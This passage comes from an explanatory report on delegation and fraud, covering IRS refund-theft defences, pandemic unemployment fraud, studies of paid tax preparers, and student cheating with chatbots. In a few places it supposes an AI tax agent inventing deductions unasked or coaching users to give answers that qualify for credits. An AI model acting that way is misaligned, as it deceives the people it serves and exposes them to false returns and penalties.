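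Another filter looks for clusters of returns that share an address or a bank account. TIGTA had pressed for it after finding $8.1 million in suspicious refunds from five addresses. TIGTA reports that the filter had stopped 517,316 returns and about $3.1 billion by October 2014. In an audit published the following May, TIGTA (2015) found that the filter was still missing some clusters.

The IRS also made it harder to cash out, the same step targeted by the pressure on spammers' banks. TIGTA had found at least ten bank accounts that had each received more than 300 refunds. One had received 590, worth $909,267, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The IRS was slow to set a limit because relatives sometimes share an account. Since January 2015 it has deposited no more than three refunds in any one account or on any one card, and it sent further refunds as paper cheques. Receiving 590 refunds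 by direct deposit would now take at least 197 accounts. The limit's separate effect is hard to measure because the filters were improving at the same time.

To protect individual taxpayers, the IRS has sent six-digit identity PINs to theft victims since 2011. It rejects any electronic return in a victim's name that lacks the right PIN. In January 2014 it began offering PINs more widely in Florida, Georgia and Washington, DC. By 1 March 2026 it had issued 6.6 million PINs for that filing season. Even if every holder filed a return, they would make up only about 4 per cent of taxpayers.

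Thieves adapted to several of these measures. The IRS confirmed identities remotely by asking about previous addresses or mortgage lenders, and criminals could buy the answers. Between January 2014 and May 2015, they got into about 724,000 taxpayers' accounts through the IRS's online service for past tax records, which helped them file returns that looked consistent with earlier years. In March 2016, the IRS suspended its online tool for retrieving lost identity PINs because it wasn't secure enough.

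The IRS estimated that about 7,200 fraudulent returns got past its identity questions in 2015 and cost $30 million. It left out returns whose figures closely matched employers' records, on the grounds that nobody could tell which of them came from thieves. GAO calculated that if thieves had filed 5 to 10 per cent of those returns, the loss would rise to between $116 million and $203 million.

AI may be able to answer a fraudster's identity questions online or by phone, but it can't yet replace the person who has to appear at a tax office. GAO cites government technology specialists who found that proving a false identity in person is costly on a large scale, because each attempt takes a human being.

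### The Security Summit and earlier W-2s

In March 2015 the IRS formed the Security Summit, a partnership with state tax agencies and tax companies. About 40 state agencies and 20 companies had joined by spring 2016. They agreed to share information about suspicious returns and to improve identity checks. Their data-sharing centre opened as a pilot in January 2017 and grew from 18 organisations to 60 in little more than a year, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA sees IRS’s Security Summit partnership as key*.

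The centre's measured benefit is modest. The IRS credits it with protecting $277.7 million between 2017 and August 2025, or about $32 million a year. This figure leaves out some of the Summit's achievements, such as the data fields its members developed for use in the IRS's filters. In 2020, the IRS measured the centre's success only by its number of participants, and growth in membership is weak evidence of how much fraud it prevented.

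Congress made the most important change with the PATH Act, which became law on 18 December 2015. The act moved the deadline for employers' W-2s to 31 January, starting in 2017, and made the IRS wait until 15 February before paying refunds that include either of two tax credits for low-income working families. These changes let the IRS check wages before paying many of the early refunds. By 2018 it was loading W-2s into its screening system every week, according to GAO.

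There was good reason to expect this to work, because false wages and withholding accounted for $1.3 billion of the $1.6 billion in undetected theft that TIGTA found in the 2014 season. Thieves also saw that it threatened them. In March 2016, before the new deadline took effect, the IRS warned payroll staff about emails from criminals who posed as company executives and asked for employees' W-2s. With a real W-2, a thief can file a return that matches the employer's records.

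The IRS estimates in *Fraud Prevention* (2021) that payments to identity thieves fell by 88 per cent between 2016 and 2018. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, attempts halved and the share of attempted dollars that thieves received fell from about 16 per cent to 4 per cent. That share was still between 14 and 18 per cent in 2016, after four years of better filters. Its sharp fall soon after the W-2 deadline moved is the best evidence that third-party reporting stopped fraud that the filters alone could not, although the filters also kept improving.

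Attempted refund fraud fell as defences improved, whereas spam had increased. Unlike an extra email, each false return uses up a stolen identity, needs an account for the refund and carries a risk of prison. When fewer returns succeeded, thieves seem to have filed fewer of them or moved on to other targets.

### How long the response took

Losses were already above $5 billion in 2011, so the rise had begun earlier. TIGTA's estimates began to fall in 2012. The IRS's fell in 2014, partly because the method changed. The detection lag was therefore one to three years from the first loss estimate, plus an unknown number of years before it. Losses took about seven years to become small.

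Much of the delay was political. In 2012, TIGTA named late wage data as a cause of the problem. In 2014, the Treasury asked Congress to make the deadline earlier, and Congress did so at the end of 2015, with effect from January 2017. The technology to compare the figures had existed throughout. GAO notes that the IRS hadn't worked out the costs and benefits of an earlier deadline, and payroll firms warned that employers would have to correct more forms if they were rushed.

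In the 2015 fiscal year, the IRS spent about $470 million on all its work against refund fraud and identity theft. That work took the equivalent of more than 4,000 full-time employees.

### The 2025 and 2026 filing seasons

The filters still stop billions of dollars a year, including $4.2 billion in 2024 and $2.8 billion in 2025 up to late November, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026). The 2025 figure may grow as the IRS finishes its reviews. The IRS now confirms fewer fraudulent returns than it used to, but each claims more money on average. The 185,000 it confirmed for 2024 claimed an average of about $22,700, compared with about $6,900 for the returns it caught in 2011.

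Early IRS figures for 2026 are poor evidence of how much fraud people are attempting. By 26 February the IRS had flagged 1.3 million returns for possible identity theft, up from 678,000 at the same point in 2025, and had confirmed 19,000 as thefts, up from 6,000. But according to TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), managers said that the filters had selected unusually few returns in early 2025 and that 2026 was a return to normal. Other kinds of fraudulent return fell over the same period, from 58,276 to 32,875, which managers also attribute to a change in procedure.

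Blocked refunds show no sign of a surge since chatbots became common. They totaled about $6 billion in 2018 and have been lower in the last two years. This evidence is limited because the total leaves out false returns that pass the filters, and neither of TIGTA's 2026 reports estimates how much thieves received. *IRS Paid $186M In Refunds Despite ID Theft Flags, TIGTA Says* (Cameron, 2021) gives the closest thing to a later figure for losses. The $186 million covers 2020 filings with warning signs, not proven theft, but it falls within the IRS's range for 2018.

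Third-party reporting still has gaps. Employers' W-2s now arrive in January, but forms for pension income and certain gambling winnings aren't due until 31 March. In the 2024 season, the IRS lacked the form for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension income. Those 15 million returns claimed more than $46 billion in refunds, presumably nearly all legitimate. The IRS estimates that earlier deadlines would protect $944 million over ten years, which is much less than the losses in 2013.

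Fraud detection also delays many honest taxpayers. In 2024 the filters held up 2.4 million legitimate returns, about one in 70 of all returns filed. That was 13 for every confirmed theft, though another 1.8 million flagged returns fell into neither group. Victims of actual theft wait far longer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS, reported that about 387,000 of their cases were open at the end of the 2025 filing season and were taking about 20 months to resolve.

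A year later the backlog exceeded 500,000, and the IRS answered only 19 per cent of calls to the line for people whose refunds it had frozen, Columbia Gorge News reports. The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, according to Accounting Today's *After 'successful' season, new IRS problems loom*. Automatic filters can keep flagging returns when the IRS has fewer employees, but people still have to sort out the mistakes.

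### Unemployment claims in the pandemic

During the pandemic, American unemployment insurance paid out large sums and dropped its usual checks for some claimants. States run the scheme and had already accepted claims online for years. Normally a former employer can confirm that a claimant worked there and lost the job. In March 2020 Congress extended benefits to self-employed people and others who had no employer to confirm their claims. They could certify their own eligibility, and at first they didn't have to prove past earnings. Until the end of July the federal government also added $600 a week to each claimant's benefit.

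GAO attributes the heightened risk of fraud to the states' need to pay quickly, the unprecedented number of claims and the creation of four emergency programmes. As in the tax case, a thief could file online with a stolen identity, but for many claims the state would never receive an employer's record to check them against.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of the roughly $900 billion that unemployment programmes paid out. In 2013, refund theft cost the IRS a little under 2 per cent of what it usually paid in refunds. The comparison is loose because GAO's estimate covers every kind of unemployment fraud, including false claims that people made in their own names.

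Investigators can examine only a sample of claims closely, so GAO reached its figure by using a statistical model of fraud risk to estimate the fraud among the rest. GAO's earlier, cruder estimate of over $60 billion applied the lowest plausible fraud rate for the regular programme to all the money, including the emergency programmes, as GAO explained at the time. This estimate was probably too low, because the emergency programmes had weaker checks. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated more than $76 billion, according to RealClearPolicy (2023).

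The Labor Department objected that the new model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and criticised its sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department didn't dispute that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic. States identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds but classified only $5.3 billion of that as fraud, about a twentieth of GAO's lower figure. The $5.3 billion is a minimum, because a state can't classify a claim as fraudulent if it never investigates it.

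Several checks on the unemployment programme for self-employed workers came too late. The Labor Department's inspector general warned in May 2020 that self-certification left the programme open to fraud, but Congress didn't require proof of past work until a law enacted on 27 December 2020. The requirement applied to new applicants from the end of January 2021, and the same law gave states until late January to start verifying the identities of the programme's applicants. By then the programme had been paying claims for most of a year.

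Ten months is a short detection lag compared with the years Congress took to move the W-2 deadline. The losses were still about five or six times what TIGTA had forecast for five years of refund theft, because so much money was paid out during those months. People could already file claims online before 2020, but the amounts available and the missing verification checks were new. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

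GAO reports that by May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1 per cent of the estimated total. According to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023), Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars in assistance to the states the following month as part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, and GAO said the cut had hurt future efforts to prevent fraud.

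## Handing tax returns to preparers and software

In the 2024 fiscal year, 57 per cent of individual American filers, more than 85 million people, used a paid preparer, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). Most of the rest use software. Few other kinds of delegation are as common or have left as many audit records, so tax returns are a good place to test whether people cheat more when someone else fills in the form.

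In most states anyone can become a tax preparer. Attorneys, certified accountants and enrolled agents must follow the IRS's standards of practice. Most enrolled agents qualify by passing an IRS exam. Other preparers, called unenrolled preparers, need little more than an identification number. They made up about two thirds of the 870,000 registered preparers in December 2025, up from 55 per cent in 2014. In 2011 the IRS introduced tests and training for them, but the courts ruled that it lacked the authority, and Congress has not granted that authority since.

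### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

A preparer can make a tax return more or less honest, depending on how clear the law is, according to Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991) in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*. Preparers discourage evasion when a rule is clear, because helping a client break it exposes them to a penalty with no defence. When a rule is ambiguous, as with the line between a business trip and a holiday, a preparer can find a reading that favours the client and argue for it in an audit.

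Audit data from the period fit this account. Researchers used the IRS's published rulings to measure how ambiguous each part of the return was, then compared professionally prepared and self-prepared returns line by line. Preparers seemed to enforce the clear requirements and exploit the ambiguous ones. People who want to evade taxes may choose preparers who will help them, but comparing lines partly addresses this problem because a client's general willingness to cheat should show up on clear lines too. Some clients, though, may hire a professional because they have many ambiguous items. The audit data also count a claim as non-compliant whenever the IRS disagrees with it, even though the preparer may be right on an ambiguous point.

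An AI system that knows tax law could have the same mixed effect. It would catch a forgotten bank statement, but it would also make aggressive readings of the law available to people who could not afford an accountant.

### Nineteen undercover visits

In early 2014 GAO investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly chosen offices of tax-preparation chains, all in one metropolitan area in a state that doesn't regulate preparers. McTigue's Senate testimony, *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), reports the results. In ten visits the investigators posed as a waitress with unreported cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. In the other nine they posed as a mechanic with investments, whose family also earned money from private repairs and babysitting. They told the preparers about all of this income.

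Only two preparers calculated the right refund. One refund was too low, by $52, and 16 were too high, by as much as $3,718. Carelessness might explain some of this imbalance, because the scenarios contained several kinds of income that a preparer could overlook. But some preparers clearly left out income knowingly. Two showed the mechanic his refund with and without his side income and then left that income off the return. Another told the waitress that she didn't need to report tips missing from her W-2.

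Preparers omitted the tips or side income in 12 of the 19 visits. But eight of nine preparers correctly entered the mechanic's investment income, which appeared on a form that the fund also sends to the IRS.

These clients hadn't asked anyone to cheat, so an honest taxpayer who trusted the preparer would have signed a false return. The same would happen to a taxpayer who trusted an AI agent that invented deductions unasked. The visits can't show how common this is, because GAO chose only chains with at least ten offices and left out accountancy and law firms. In an earlier round in 2006, GAO found mistakes on all 19 visits.

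### Comparing audited returns

McTigue reports that random audits for the 2006 to 2009 tax years found errors on about 60 per cent of returns by paid preparers and 50 per cent of self-prepared ones. The median additional tax owed was $354 on the preparers' returns and $169 on the self-prepared ones. Neither comparison accounts for preparers getting more of the complicated returns. Some of the errors also come from what clients tell preparers.

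The gap between paid preparers' returns and self-prepared ones was narrow on some of the lines that are hardest to check. Among returns that reported business income, auditors found errors in it on 77 per cent of those done by paid preparers and 73 per cent of the self-prepared ones. For the tax on unreported tips, the figures were 52 and 51 per cent. People who do their own taxes already get these lines wrong so often that a preparer can't add many more errors, although the amounts misreported might still grow.

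The type of preparer matters as well. An IRS study examined the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers that depends largely on their earnings and children. It found overclaims on 47 per cent of self-prepared returns and 51 per cent of returns done by paid preparers, a difference the Tax Foundation notes is not statistically significant. But among paid preparers, unenrolled preparers had the worst record, with overclaims making up 33 per cent of the credit claimed on their returns, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2020).

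Requiring preparers to study and pass an exam may make returns more accurate, though evidence from two states can't prove it. Oregon has had such a requirement since the 1970s, and GAO found that the odds of an accurate return from a paid preparer were 72 per cent higher there than for comparable returns elsewhere. If 40 per cent of returns elsewhere were accurate, about 53 per cent would be accurate in Oregon. California also regulates preparers, but with lighter requirements, and its returns were less accurate than those in the rest of the country.

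### Two answers from the same audits

Studies of about 50,000 random audits of 1979 returns show that the conclusion can reverse once researchers account for which taxpayers choose to use a preparer. The figures below come from *Tax Return Preparers and Tax Evasion* (Dubin, Kalsow and Udell, 1998). "Practitioners" are certified accountants, attorneys and similar professionals. "Evasion" is any tax the auditor added, whether or not the taxpayer meant to avoid it.

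| Who prepared the return | Share of returns | Share of evasion | Average evasion | Average business, investment and property income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer | 44% | 23% | $112 | $963 |
| An unpaid helper | 11% | 4% | $130 | $740 |
| A paid preparer without practitioner status | 29% | 31% | $225 | $2,255 |
| A practitioner | 17% | 43% | $655 | $7,252 |

Practitioners' clients evaded nearly six times as much tax as people who did their own returns, but they also had over seven times as much of the income that is easiest to hide. For each dollar of such income, practitioners' clients evaded about 9 cents in tax, compared with 12 cents for people who did their own returns.

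Dubin and colleagues corrected for selection by estimating how likely different taxpayers were to choose each kind of help, then using those probabilities to adjust the estimates of evasion. They concluded that practitioners lowered evasion and that the other kinds of help made no difference. Erard (1993), in *Taxation with Representation*, had also modelled the choice of preparer and the evasion together, but found that accountants and attorneys were associated with more evasion. Erard used individual returns from the same year, while Dubin and colleagues had only averages for 58 tax districts, though they distinguished four kinds of preparation rather than three. Because the answer depends so much on the statistical model, neither result deserves much confidence.

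The newer *Seeking Professional Help* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has better data, from about 135,000 random audits between 2006 and 2014. Because people who hire preparers may differ in honesty from those who don't, it uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether people hire a preparer but has no other connection with how honestly they report. Differences in reporting that follow this variable should reflect the preparer's influence and not the client's character. By this method, using a paid preparer increased underreported income by roughly $3,900 per return, or $585 in lost tax at a 15 per cent rate. The estimate depends on the assumption that the variable has no other connection with honesty, which nobody can fully test.

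DeBacker and colleagues also found that returns prepared by volunteers for low-income taxpayers were about as compliant as self-prepared returns. If handing over the form were enough to make people cheat, the volunteers' clients would have cheated more too. Paid preparers may behave differently because large refunds bring customers back, or they may serve different people. If commercial incentives are the reason, an AI product that competes by promising bigger refunds is more worrying than one that doesn't.

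By contrast, *Tax Practitioner Credentials and the Incidence of IRS Audit Adjustments* found significantly fewer adjustments on paid preparers' returns in a random selection of the audits that IRS offices carried out in 1997 and 1998. But the IRS usually picks returns for these audits because something looks wrong, and a professional return may look suspicious merely because it is complicated. A low adjustment rate in this group is therefore weak evidence about returns that the IRS never picked.

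### Clients who find a lenient accountant

In Italy, nearly all sole proprietors use an accountant, so researchers can compare one accountant's clients with another's. *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) studied 4.7 million of these businesses from 2007 to 2013, using audits that were effectively random after controlling for the data the tax agency used to choose whom to audit. When an accountant's other clients evaded one standard deviation more, a taxpayer's own evasion was about 8 per cent above the average. The link disappeared when the researchers replaced each taxpayer's accountant in the data with a similar one nearby.

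To see whether evaders seek out lenient accountants, the researchers followed people who changed accountants. Those who left one with many evading clients tended to end up with another of the same kind. This was also true of about 206,000 taxpayers who had to choose a new accountant because theirs had closed. Evidently, many people who want to evade taxes already find a willing human, much as participants in one of the laboratory experiments preferred dishonest agents when they could choose.

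Accountants also spread caution among their clients. When the tax agency audited one of an accountant's clients, that client reported 7.5 per cent more income the following year, and the accountant's other clients reported about 1.5 per cent more. Battaglini and colleagues estimate that if every accountant in the country had one more client audited, the total increase in income reported by the other clients would be 56 per cent as large as the increase reported by the audited clients.

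American data show the same connection between preparers and suspected evasion but don't establish its cause. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization*, followed taxpayers who switched preparers between 2011 and 2020. Moving to a preparer one standard deviation better at cutting tax reduced a client's tax by 0.5 per cent of income, or $300 on an income of $60,000. Moving to a worse one had the opposite effect. Comparing the same person before and after a switch controls for fixed differences between clients, such as a lasting willingness to evade, but some clients may have switched because their willingness changed.

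Avivi and colleagues found that preparers who saved their clients more tax also had more clients selected for audit, but they can't tell whether those preparers caused evasion or attracted evaders. They estimate that tax revenue would rise by $54.4 billion if the paid preparer industry disappeared. That figure includes legal tax savings. Because they calculated income from tax returns, it also leaves out cash income that never appears on a return.

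### Tax software

Software is a closer precedent for AI than human preparers are, but researchers have studied it much less. Audit studies seldom treat software users as a separate group. Avivi and colleagues, for example, count them as preparing their own returns, so their comparison is largely between human preparers and software.

The accounting researchers Ethan LaMothe and Donna Bobek asked about 200 American taxpayers to imagine preparing a return with either software or a tax professional. People were more willing to lie to the software. They also felt less as though they were dealing with another person and thought they were less likely to get caught. Participants were assigned at random, so differences between people who choose software and people who choose professionals can't explain the result, but they only stated what they would do. In the laboratory tax game, people likewise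 asked a chatbot to declare slightly less income than they asked a human to declare.

If this effect were large in real filing, the share of all tax owed that people and companies pay voluntarily and on time should have fallen as software spread. The IRS estimates that this share was about 84 per cent for 2001 and 85 per cent for 2014 to 2016. Over that period, software replaced paper forms for most people who did their own taxes. The estimates are too imprecise to reveal a small change, and better reporting by banks and brokers may have offset some extra cheating. Still, they make a large rise in evasion because of software unlikely.

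### Why third-party reporting limits the effect

The best evidence on what stops people from cheating comes from a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011. The Danish tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had failed to report about 0.3 per cent of the income that employers, banks and others had also reported, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that only they could report. About 95 per cent of income was also reported by others, so overall evasion was only a little over 2 per cent.

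The following year, the agency sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Those who received them declared more self-reported income but no more of the income that third parties had reported, where they had almost nothing left to correct. The result is hard to explain by honesty alone, because many Danes cheated on the income that nobody could check.

American figures follow the same gradient. The IRS published these estimates for the 2014 to 2016 tax years.

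| What the IRS receives | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A third-party report, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| A third-party report, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| A partial report | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or no report | Profits of sole proprietors, rents | 55% |

The 55 per cent is partly modelled, because the IRS adds an allowance for income its auditors miss. People who want to evade tax may also choose to work for cash. Even so, differences in character cannot explain all of such a wide range, and the Danish letters show that the same taxpayers can respond differently depending on the kind of income.

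Delegation therefore has little effect on a wage earner's return, and most of the room for extra cheating is in business income. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)*, individuals' unreported business income accounted for 51.9 per cent of non-compliance with the individual income tax, compared with 6 per cent for EITC overclaims. But the misreporting rate for business income is already 55 per cent, so it can't even double.

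Small checks can also have large effects. Until 1987, American taxpayers could reduce their tax by listing dependent children without proving that the children existed. Congress then required a Social Security number for each dependent aged five or older, and the number of dependents on tax returns fell by about 7 million, or roughly 9 per cent, in one year. Some of those dependents had been invented, while others were real children whose divorced parents had both been claiming them. The economists Sara LaLumia and James Sallee later pointed out that far more taxpayers could have invented a dependent but hadn't.

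To count towards the EITC, a child must live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. A Social Security number proves that the child exists, but no employer or bank reports where the child lives. A GAO report reproduced by Tax Notes gives this lack of third-party data as one reason such claims are hard to verify. In the 2006 to 2008 tax years, claims for children who didn't qualify were the costliest type of EITC error, at between $7.2 billion and $10.4 billion a year. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing filing errors via outreach to tax preparers and clients* (2025) cites an IRS estimate of more than $24 billion in overpayments in 2023 from the EITC and two other credits. Many of these errors are honest mistakes, since the rules about children and custody are complicated. An AI system could reduce errors by asking users the right questions, or increase them by coaching users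 to give answers that qualify for the credit.

### AI systems and tax returns in 2025 and 2026

AI has become part of ordinary tax preparation. In November 2025, Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, announced a deal with OpenAI to offer Intuit products inside ChatGPT.

Early tests of general-purpose models mostly found honest mistakes. In *TaxCalcBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the tax software company Column Tax, the best models of the time correctly calculated fewer than a third of the simplified federal returns, even when given all the necessary information. They misread tax tables and misjudged who qualified for credits. Models have improved greatly since then, and an AI agent can also use conventional tax software for the arithmetic.

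The IRS has no easy way to count returns that people prepare with a chatbot. A paid preparer must enter an identification number, but someone who copies a chatbot's figures into a tax program leaves that field blank, like any other self-preparer. Random audits won't produce quick estimates either. The study by DeBacker and colleagues appeared ten years after the last audits it used. So there is no reliable figure for false claims that AI has caused, and the lack of a visible surge in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence that none occurred.

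Bad tax advice on social media is a rough precedent for bad tax advice from AI. From 2022, videos and posts urged ordinary employees to claim credits meant for farmers, off-road businesses or the self-employed. By August 2025 the IRS had imposed more than 32,000 penalties for such claims, worth over $162 million, or about $5,000 each. Even ten times as many claimants would have been about one in 500 taxpayers. The IRS would find it harder to notice a chatbot giving the same advice privately than a popular video, but its filters would process the false claims in the same way.

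The IRS's existing methods for dealing with bad preparers won't transfer easily to AI. The agency uses software to identify preparers whose returns probably contain errors, and staff then send warning letters, phone or visit them, or audit their clients. All of this depends on the preparer's identification number, so it already fails with "ghost" preparers, who take money for preparing returns but don't sign them. The IRS had planned a single strategy for preparers across all its programmes, but officials told GAO in June 2025 that they couldn't carry it out during staff cuts and a reorganisation, and it still wasn't in place that December. An AI company would at least be easier to find than a ghost preparer, and a correction to its product could reach millions of returns at once.

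## Coursework, expense receipts and damage photographs since chatbots arrived

Coursework is the best record of what ordinary people do once they can delegate a dishonest task to an AI system. Students took up chatbots early, and researchers had already been asking students about cheating for decades. Nobody can yet count the false tax returns that people have written with chatbots. Expense receipts, photographs of damage and refund requests are closer to fraud in the usual sense, because they involve money, but the data on them are much poorer.

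Before ChatGPT, students could buy an essay from a website or a classmate, but that took money, time and an accomplice. After its release in November 2022, ChatGPT could write one free in about a minute. Within a week The Atlantic had published an essay headed "The College Essay Is Dead", and many teachers expected cheating to rise sharply.

### The same questions before and after ChatGPT

In the first good test, *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys from three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and found that cheating had stayed about the same. In autumn 2023, 60 to 70 per cent of students reported some recent cheating, much as in earlier years, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024).

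The questions came from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford University. Lee explained in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education that they ask about particular acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, and never ask students whether they cheat. In 2019, between 21 and 30 per cent of students admitted to paraphrasing or copying a few sentences without naming the source, depending on whether their school was private, public or charter. In 2023 the range was 25 to 31 per cent. Lee, Pope and Miles, who report these figures in Phi Delta Kappan, treat the difference as noise.

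A follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), covered 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. It also found that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating.

Two features of these surveys limit how large an increase in cheating they can detect. If about 65 per cent of students already cheat, the number of cheaters can't rise by more than about half. The surveys also count cheaters rather than acts of cheating, so a student who used to copy one homework assignment a month and now gives every assignment to a chatbot counts as one cheater both before and after the change.

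### Using AI, breaking a rule with it, and cheating at all

Reports about AI in education often mix up three figures: the share of students who use AI, the share who break a rule with it, and the share who cheat by any method. Nearly all students now use AI. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025, and 94 per cent had used AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Most had used it to explain concepts or summarise articles, and some courses now require students to use AI.

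| Students surveyed | Use AI | Break a rule with it | Cheat at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 US research universities, spring 2024 | about 67% | at least 6% | not given |
| Australian survey, 2024 | not given | 14% copied AI text without saying so | 57% (any plagiarism) |
| British undergraduates, December 2025 | 95% | 12% pasted in AI text, sometimes with permission | not given |
| Harvard seniors, 2026 | 89% | 33% | 25% |

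The first row comes from a study of more than 95,000 students by Igor Chirikov and colleagues, which Kapoor describes for the University of California. At least 9 per cent of the students who used AI had cheated with it, or about 6 per cent of all students. The researchers questioned students indirectly to encourage honest answers. Chirikov says that a survey from 2024 already feels "from a past life". He also considers the estimate conservative, partly because it depends on students recognising that what they did was against the rules.

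*The Graduating Class of 2026* (Lemann and Ory, 2026) reports, without comment, that more Harvard seniors said they had used AI against an instructor's orders than said they had cheated. At least 8 in every 100 seniors must have used AI in a way they knew their instructor had forbidden and then answered that they had not cheated. A researcher interviewed by Education Week (2026) suspected that many teenagers also misuse chatbots without thinking of it as cheating.

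This makes trends in self-reported cheating hard to interpret. The share of Harvard seniors who admitted to cheating fell from 47 per cent in the class of 2024 to 25 per cent in the class of 2026, while forbidden AI use stayed at about a third. Other cheating may have declined after the pandemic, when the class of 2024 had taken its first courses online. Students may also have stopped calling what they do with a chatbot cheating. Surveys that name specific acts, as the high school surveys do, mostly avoid this problem.

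Students' opinions about what is acceptable have also changed. In the British poll, the share who had put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025 and 12 per cent in the latest round. The share who thought this acceptable rose from 3 to 6 to 15 per cent. The latest rise in acceptance is well beyond the poll's margin of error of about three points. The latest rise in pasting is only slightly larger than that margin, and a different company ran the 2024 poll. Still, direct pasting has probably grown a good deal, and many of the students who do it see nothing wrong with it. These students may not feel the discomfort about lying that the delegation experiments suggest vague instructions ease.

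Surveys produce the highest figures when they ask about other people's behaviour. In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly 60 per cent of American teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". The headline *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) summarises that belief fairly, but students at a school where everybody has heard about the same five cheats would give the same answer as students at a school where half the pupils cheat.

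### Replacement of older methods

Other forms of cheating have declined as AI cheating has grown, and few students cheat only with AI. This is what we would expect if AI mainly gives a better tool to students who already cheat.

The clearest evidence comes from Western Sydney University in Australia, where researchers have asked students the same questions about seven kinds of plagiarism every five years since 2004, and added one about AI in 2024. *Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the share of students who had plagiarised at least once fell in every round, from over 80 per cent in 2004 to 57 per cent in 2024. In 2024, 14 per cent of students had copied from AI, including 12 per cent who had also plagiarised in some older way and 2 per cent who had not.

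So AI had added at most about 2 plagiarists per 100 students by 2024, and fewer if some of those 2 would otherwise have copied from a website. It may have led the other 12 to plagiarise more often, but the survey can't measure that. Eighty-eight per cent of the Western Sydney students who had copied AI text word for word knew that it was plagiarism.

Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares three rounds of surveys of American high school students between early 2024 and autumn 2025. Working together on tasks meant to be done alone became less common, as did copying a classmate's homework, though by a smaller amount. Unauthorised use of AI rose slightly, and most other kinds of cheating stayed level. The rounds ranged from about 6,500 to 22,500 students, so a different mix of schools could explain small changes. But the two habits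 that declined both depend on a willing friend, which makes them the ones a chatbot replaces most directly.

About nine in ten high school students told Challenge Success in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years that they hadn't used AI to write an entire paper. Lee, Pope and Miles point out that the share who had is similar to the share who handed in copied or purchased papers before chatbots existed.

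### Misconduct records at universities

Official records agree with the surveys but are weaker evidence than they seem. The Guardian's *Revealed* used freedom of information law to obtain figures on proven misconduct from 131 British universities, and NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* reports the AI cases from the same investigation.

| Academic year | Proven plagiarism per 1,000 students | Proven AI cases per 1,000 students | Both |
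|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 19.0 | | |
| 2022–23 | | 1.6 | |
| 2023–24 | 15.2 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| 2024–25 (projected from early data) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 |

Together, the two kinds of case barely rose between 2019–20 and 2023–24 and then fell, according to early data, although headlines focused on the AI figure, which more than tripled in a year. The Daily Campus' *How much cheating and AI misuse goes on at UConn Storrs?* (2026) found that the University of Connecticut's student conduct office has also opened fewer misconduct investigations overall while AI cases have increased. The office's busiest year was 2020, when the pandemic moved exams online and chatbots weren't yet available.

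However, proven cases would fall even if cheating stayed constant, because AI text is harder to prove. Matching software can find the website a student copied from, but a chatbot's essay has no original to find. The projection is 7.5 proven cases per 1,000 students, while 120 per 1,000 told Stephenson and Armstrong that they had pasted AI text into assessed work. That is 16 times as many, although some of those students had permission and the poll asked whether they had ever done it, not whether they had done it that year. At Harvard, 93 per cent of the seniors who had broken the rules with AI said nobody found out, and 2.6 per cent had been disciplined.

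Since chatbots arrived, the number of people attempting to cheat on coursework has changed less than the success rate. In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested how often such cheating succeeds by submitting AI-written answers to real take-home exams under invented student names. Markers missed 94 per cent of them, and the AI-written answers received higher grades on average than those of real students.

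### Two exams taken at home in 2026

Nearly all the reassuring surveys date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. Two cases from 2026 suggest that cheating can now be much more common when people take an important exam with no supervisor in the room.

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, let a class take its midterm exam at home because some students were uneasy in classrooms after a shooting on campus. The average score was 96 per cent, although earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 and Serrano had made the questions harder. When he gave the exam to ChatGPT, its answers closely resembled the students'. The average fell to 48.6 per cent on the final exam, which was held in person, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. Fortune reports that 27 of the 86 students never took the final, and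 that 22 of those 27 had scored 100 on the midterm.

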